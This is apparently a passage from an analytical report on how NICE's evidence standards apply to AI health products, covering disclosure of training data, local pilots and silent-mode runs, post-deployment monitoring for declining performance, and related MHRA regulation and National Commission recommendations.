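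Disclosure can still have consequences if buyers insist on it. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* describes a hospital's search for a commercial grading tool. The team interviewed clinicians, nurses, engineers and managers about their needs, and compared six products that had the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity. It ruled out others that had too little public information, didn't work with standard cameras, or were certified only by their makers. The hospital eventually developed its own tool, but that makes it an unusually capable buyer, and a GP practice could hardly do the same.

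Independent testing would spare local buyers much of this work. Eyes On Eyecare's *Study demonstrates accuracy of new platform for comparing AI-based DR screening systems* (2026) reports on a platform for comparing the accuracy of several products in a real screening programme. The results don't depend on what each company says about its training data, and one comparison can serve many buyers. But many other uses of AI don't have as much test data as England's eye-screening programme, which produces more than 12 million images a year.

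Healthcare Today's *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer* (2026) reports that NICE's independent committee has recommended five AI tools in draft guidance, so radiology departments won't be alone in weighing the evidence for them. Departments will still need the information in standard 19, because NICE considers deployment issues outside the scope of its guidance, and each department has to find out whether a tool works with its own scanners.

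### Products built on another company's model

NICE recognises that the company selling a product may not be the one that developed it, but doesn't say what the seller should do if it can't get the developer's information. This is a serious gap for products built on general-purpose language models, such as AI scribes. If the firm that trained the model has not disclosed its data, the company selling the scribe can't describe the datasets or give their size and diversity. It can report only the data it used to adapt the model and the consultations it used to test the finished product. It also can't rule out that a public test set was in the original training data, which would inflate the product's score on that test.

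A buyer could decide that such a product fails standard 5, or could accept it because NICE calls the information only "one indicator" of quality. Rejecting such products would exclude useful ones over a fact that their sellers can't discover, so it seems more sensible to accept the gap and require better testing in return. Testing on new local recordings that the model's maker can't have seen would fairly measure ordinary performance, whatever was in the training data. It is less likely to reveal rare failures, such as mistakes with an unusual drug name or a strong accent, unless the buyer deliberately tests for them.

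### The case for flexible standards

NICE has good reasons not to set numerical thresholds. The same 21 standards cover rota software and stroke detection, and no minimum dataset size would suit both. A high minimum could also exclude products for rare diseases, and any figure might soon be out of date.

The right level of accuracy depends on how the service uses the product, even for a single task. The Scottish software correctly cleared 67.4% of cases that needed no further attention. A newer machine-learning product cleared only 54%, but picked up 95.7% of the cases that did need attention, against 90.5% for the Scottish software. These figures come from different studies, so they don't show which product is better. The newer product might be the safer choice as a filter before human graders. If its results led straight to hospital referrals, it would send many people to eye clinics unnecessarily.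 An evaluator who applied a single accuracy threshold could reject a product that suits one role, or approve it for another where it does harm.

These are arguments against numbers in a general framework. They have much less force against numbers for a particular use, which is what Macdonald and colleagues set out to provide for eye screening in England. They planned a target product profile, a document that tells developers what a product needs in order to be usable in practice. Each entry pairs a characteristic with a specification, such as "target population" with people with diabetes aged 12 or older. Earlier profiles had little to say about AI, so the researchers took the AI-specific characteristics from NICE's framework, which they called a gold standard. (They were not neutral judges: Denniston, who led the study, had helped to develop NICE's AI standards, and one of the team was from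 NICE.)

The researchers intended to draft the specifications from interviews with patients, health professionals, managers and regulators, then put them to an online vote of more than 100 people. They let developers vote online but excluded them from the final meeting because developers had a conflict of interest. This process could turn the disclosure items in NICE's standards into requirements, with patients and staff helping to decide what was good enough.

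The researchers expected to finish the voting stage in July 2024. They have since published a review of earlier profiles, *Target product profiles for digital health technologies including those with artificial intelligence* (Macdonald, Hogg and colleagues, 2025). It covers 14 profiles, only one of them specifically for AI, and condenses their 248 characteristics to 33. NICE asks for a description of the product's input data and target population. Half of the profiles described the input data, and only four described the target population.

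The finished eye-screening profile does not seem to have been published yet. In June 2026, the journal's page for *Target Product Profile for a Machine Learning–Automated Retinal Imaging Analysis Software* listed two later articles that cited the protocol, and neither was the profile. In May 2026, the UK National Screening Committee still did not recommend automated grading. However, its latest evidence review concluded that some systems were as good as the first human grader and that the NHS could test them in real services.

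## How performance is checked before and after deployment

A product that did well in a study may still fail in a particular hospital, or work there at first and get worse later. NICE's standard 15 covers performance in real use, and standard 16 covers monitoring after purchase.

### Evidence from a UK pilot

To meet standard 15, a company shows that it has successfully piloted its product in the UK health and care system. NICE suggests a statement from the pilot site confirming that the product:

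- was acceptable to users, who used it as expected;
- did its job to the expected level;
- fitted into the existing service;
- caused no unintended harm to patients or services;
- improved outcomes such as costs, efficiency or health.

A small company can obtain such a statement cheaply, but it is fairly weak evidence. The company usually chooses the site, and a hospital that volunteers for a pilot may be more enthusiastic or better staffed than later buyers. The hospital's staff know whether they liked the product, but they can't know that it did no harm unless someone checked, for example by following up patients whom the software had cleared.

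NICE sets no minimum length or number of patients for a pilot, but it suggests larger or longer studies for products that cost a lot or force a service to reorganise. In critical conditions, buyers can also use pilot data to reduce the uncertainty left by the studies of effectiveness under standard 14.

### Silent mode

Some products are sensitive to local conditions, and NICE gives AI as its example. The evidence for these products may include a run "in silent mode", in which the software processes the hospital's own data but staff don't use its output in anyone's care. The evaluator can then compare the output with the diagnoses patients received, without exposing patients to harm from the software's errors.

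Silent runs are good for finding gross failures, such as software that can't process images from a hospital's older scanner, but small differences in performance are much harder to detect. Suppose a hospital runs lung cancer software silently for three months, and the software detects cancer in 23 of the 25 patients who have it. That is 92%, but the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 75% to 98%. The result would rule out a very low detection rate, but it wouldn't show whether the software is as accurate as the company's study suggested.

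A silent run also can't show how staff will respond to the output. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), which covers a scheme for testing device rules on real AI products, warns that users may check a system less carefully as they get used to it being right. Only a pilot in which staff see the output can reveal this, and it may have to last a while. A careful buyer would do the silent run first, then the live pilot.

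NICE doesn't require either to happen at the buyer's own site, so a company could meet standard 15 with a statement from another hospital that has different scanners and patients. The government has since accepted a stronger principle for medical devices. In March 2025, the health technology news site HTN reported that ministers had agreed that makers of AI devices should work with health institutions before deployment to provide evidence of likely safe performance in the local setting. The MHRA's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, the government's official response to its advisers on regulation, treats poor performance in unfamiliar settings as a risk that device law already obliges makers to address.

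### The monitoring plan

Under standard 16, the company and the evaluator agree a plan for collecting data once the product is in use. The plan always covers how much people use the product, compared with what the parties expected at purchase. Where appropriate, it also covers anonymised totals for patients' outcomes or anything else the product records. Usage matters because the budget impact analysis relies on estimates of uptake. If most patients abandon a therapy app after a week, it will not produce the promised savings, even if it worked well in a trial.

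For products whose performance is "expected to change over time", the parties also agree how the company will report changes. NICE lists six things that the agreement may include:

- plans for updates, including how often the algorithms will retrain, move to a new version or change function;
- the sources of retraining data, and how the company will assess their quality;
- ways of measuring performance over time, so as to detect the effects of planned changes or of the surroundings;
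- ways of detecting a decline in certain groups of people;
- whether anyone independent reviews changes in performance;
- how and when the company will report changes, and to whom.

Retraining a model on data from hospitals that already use it can reinforce its mistakes, because radiologists may wrongly accept its suggestions and their reports may then become the training labels. An evaluator could ask the company to retrain only on cases with an independent diagnosis, such as a biopsy result.

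Measuring performance over time is also difficult because nobody knows that the software has missed a cancer until the patient is diagnosed some other way, perhaps a year later. Someone then has to link the old result to the new diagnosis, and the company usually can't do that without the hospital's records. NICE leaves the parties to settle who does this work and who pays for it.

The last two items are loosely specified. A company can answer the question about independent review by saying there is none. NICE suggests sending reports to evaluators, patients, carers and professionals. It does not list other hospitals that use the same product, though they may find the reports most useful.

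### Fixed algorithms can get worse too

The extra reporting also applies to fixed algorithms if the company plans to release new versions. It is less clear whether it applies to a fixed algorithm with no planned updates. The code stays the same, but the hospital may buy new scanners, or the local population may age. NICE's list includes such "environmental factors", but a company might argue that the list doesn't apply to a product it doesn't intend to change. For AI, the wording favours the buyer, since NICE gives products that use AI or machine learning as an example without excluding fixed ones. The wording is less helpful to the buyer of a simple risk score whose cut-off comes from ten-year-old patient records. As treatment improves, fewer patients at a given score may fall ill, and the score will overestimate their risk. It makes sense to expect change in any data-driven product over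 a contract of several years.

A company can test a new version of a fixed algorithm before release, and a hospital can compare it with the old one. An adaptive algorithm that retrains continually has no obvious moment for that test, so the company and hospital need to check it regularly and agree in advance what to do after a bad result. They could return to an earlier version, for instance, but NICE's list doesn't include that step.

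Neither retraining nor a fall in accuracy automatically triggers a new evaluation. NICE calls for one only if the product's intended purpose changes, or if new functions change both its purpose and its classification. A medical device whose purpose changes also has to go back through regulation. A company that sells an AI scribe could replace the underlying language model, and the buyer could expect a report on performance but no new evaluation.

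The MHRA found that products built on language models may start to perform functions outside their intended purpose if they lack active guardrails. This also makes the rule harder to apply, because nobody has added a function and the company may see no reason for a new evaluation. The buyer's best argument is that the intended purpose has to take account of how people are likely to use the product.

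### A decline that one hospital can't see

NICE is right to ask about decline in particular groups, because an overall figure can hide it. Suppose that ten hospitals use the same cancer software and see 1,000 cancers a year between them. The software gets worse for the smaller of two groups of patients:

| | Cancers each year | Detected in year one | Detected in year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group one | 900 | 830 (92.2%) | 830 (92.2%) |
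| Group two | 100 | 92 (92.0%) | 80 (80.0%) |
| All patients | 1,000 | 922 (92.2%) | 910 (91.0%) |

The overall rate falls by just over one percentage point, a drop few people would investigate, but missed cancers in group two rise from eight to 20.

In the combined data, breaking the results down by group would reveal the fall, but a single hospital could hardly see it. A hospital with a tenth of the cases would have ten cancers a year in group two, of which the software would miss about one in year one and two in year two. Chance often produces a difference of that size. Even after the decline, there would be a 38% chance that the software detected at least nine of the ten cancers and the hospital noticed nothing wrong.

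An analyst would need about 130 group-two cancers from before the change and 130 from after it to have an 80% chance of confirming a fall from 92% to 80%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The hospital would take 13 years to collect each set. Even the ten hospitals together would have slightly too few cases if they used one year of data from before the change and one year from after it.

Pooling data from different evaluators would make a decline in performance easier to detect. But under standard 16 each evaluator agrees its own plan with the company, so the company may be the only party that can combine the results, and it has the least incentive to report a decline. Buyers could include pooling in their plans, though the framework does not mention it. The framework also does not set a sample size, or a level of performance at which anyone has to act.

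The MHRA concluded from its tests that thresholds should be both clinically meaningful and statistically detectable. A fall in performance that matters to patients may be undetectable in ten cases, while a trivial change can be statistically significant in 100,000. A sensible plan would therefore be to set the threshold at the smallest fall that clinicians consider serious, then calculate how much data is needed to detect it. If no single hospital could collect that much, the parties would know before signing that they had to pool data.

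### Monitoring before proof of effectiveness

Some NHS programmes support early use of a promising product so that the company can gather evidence. For products entering these programmes, NICE suggests using 16 of the 21 standards. These include the monitoring plan (standard 16) but not effectiveness (14), real-world evidence (15), budget impact (17), cost-effectiveness (18) or load testing (21). A tier A product has 13 to meet, because standards 7 to 9 do not apply to that tier.

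The parties therefore agree how to monitor a product before the company has shown that it is effective. This order is reasonable because early use is supposed to produce the missing evidence. NICE assumes that a product assessed against the subset is commercially viable, has finished its design and validation, and has any regulatory approval it needs.

A plan that meets only the minimum in standard 16 would not be enough, because usage figures and outcome totals from hospitals with the product can't show that the product caused an improvement. Showing that requires a comparison, such as with similar hospitals that don't have it. In the user guide, NICE advises the company and the early adopter to design the work so that the results can support full deployment, and to check that they can finish it within the programme's timetable.

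Dropping standard 15 also removes the suggestion of a silent run, which seems a mistake. Products with little evidence behind them most need a harmless test on local data, and the test also gives the hospital a baseline for measuring any later decline. Programmes can set their own requirements, so they can still add a silent run back.

### Is the framework too static?

Bahadori and colleagues also argue that the framework doesn't suit products that keep learning. They say it relies on "static, predefined evaluation methodologies" and makes too little use of real-world evidence. They propose testing products in supervised real-world settings, sharing data between organisations, and using real-world results to update the framework.

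This is wrong as a description of the 2022 text. NICE asks how often an algorithm will retrain, on what data, and how the company will detect a decline in performance, and standard 15 is entirely about evidence from real use. The article was published three years after NICE added these standards but discusses neither of them, although its summary of the framework lists "ongoing monitoring to track performance". The article favours an initial review followed by continuous reassessment, which is close to what a buyer would get by combining the early deployment subset with a good monitoring plan.

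A narrower version of the criticism is more convincing. NICE asks the parties to agree a plan but says little about what makes a plan adequate, and it sets no consequence for poor results. A product could retrain many times and become very different from the one the buyer evaluated without needing a new evaluation, as long as its purpose stayed the same.

The article's most useful proposal may be shared stores of anonymised health data. Bahadori and colleagues want them mainly for training models, but they would also help hospitals detect declines like the one in the example. Their suggestion that machine learning could adjust NICE's evidence standards in real time is less appealing, because a small firm planning a two-year study needs to know what the standards will be when it finishes.

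### What the law requires of device makers

A voluntary plan is binding only if the parties put it in a contract. Since June 2025, regulations in Great Britain have separately required makers of medical devices to follow a written surveillance plan, collect data on their devices in use and report serious incidents to the MHRA, usually within 15 days.

These duties overlap with standard 16, but a buyer also wants to know whether staff use the product and whether it delivers the promised benefits. Incident reports are a poor way to catch a gradual decline in performance, since each missed cancer can look like an isolated error. The buyer's plan can add regular measurements that would reveal a pattern.

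The MHRA is also working on predetermined change control plans, in which the maker describes in advance the changes it intends to make to a device and the tests each new version must pass. Once the plan is approved, the maker can make those changes without seeking permission each time. The update schedule in standard 16 is similar, but it doesn't require anyone to approve the changes.

The second phase of the AI Airlock, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026, examined these plans using products including an NHS England tool for summarising hospital discharge notes. Afterwards, the MHRA wanted new guidance on what a plan should contain, which changes it can cover and when a change is too significant for a plan to cover. NICE has a representative on the programme's expert committee, so it is well placed to use the results in any revision of standard 16.

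### The National Commission's recommendations

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in September 2025 to advise it, published its recommendations on 10 September 2026 after gathering views from more than 12,000 people. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint to accelerate safe* (2026), the Commission wants AI devices to be monitored continuously in real-world settings for as long as they are in use, instead of being approved once. It also proposes that new models start under close supervision and receive fuller authorisation once they have been shown to perform well in use.

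More detail on monitoring appears in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The Commission recommends:

- more regular reporting on how AI devices perform;
- a process for manufacturers to report declining performance and emerging risks;
- a way for the MHRA to authorise changes in advance;
- contracts that set out what the manufacturer and the healthcare provider will each do to control risks;
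- fines for manufacturers that break the law.

Several of these recommendations would turn items in standard 16 into duties for device makers. Denniston, the Commission's chair, worked on both, so the similarity is better evidence of continuity than of independent agreement. In the foreword to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the chairs ask readers to judge every recommendation by its effect on everyone, including people outside the majority. Monitoring would have to include results for separate groups to pass that test.

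The recommendations on contracts could help buyers most. A hospital that writes its monitoring plan into the contract can insist on receiving the data and agree in advance that it may stop paying if performance falls too far. Hospitals can already do this, but each has to negotiate alone.

The MHRA's press release on the recommendations does not mention NICE or its framework. However, the Commission discussed NICE evaluation as one of the health system's existing sources of assurance, according to minutes issued under the shorter name National AI Commission. Das-Gupta and Begley report that their network had also recommended the framework in its submission.

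The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) records that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026 and set out first steps for each. Acceptance alone creates no legal duty. The AI Airlock's next phase will focus on surveillance after deployment, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

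Hospitals will need staff and systems for monitoring, whether a contract or the law requires it. At its third meeting, the National AI Commission discussed providers' ability to do this work, according to the minutes. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, the charity that supported the Commission's research, said "the real test" was the NHS's capacity to implement and monitor AI.

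Stronger device law would also leave out many products that the framework covers. HTN reports that, under new MHRA guidance, some voice tools are not medical devices if their makers intend them only to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. The MHRA advises users of these tools to consider what information and practices they need to deploy them safely. A hospital buying such an AI scribe can use standard 16 as a ready-made list of what to ask. The standard's voluntary status matters more here than for a regulated device, whose maker has to monitor it anyway.
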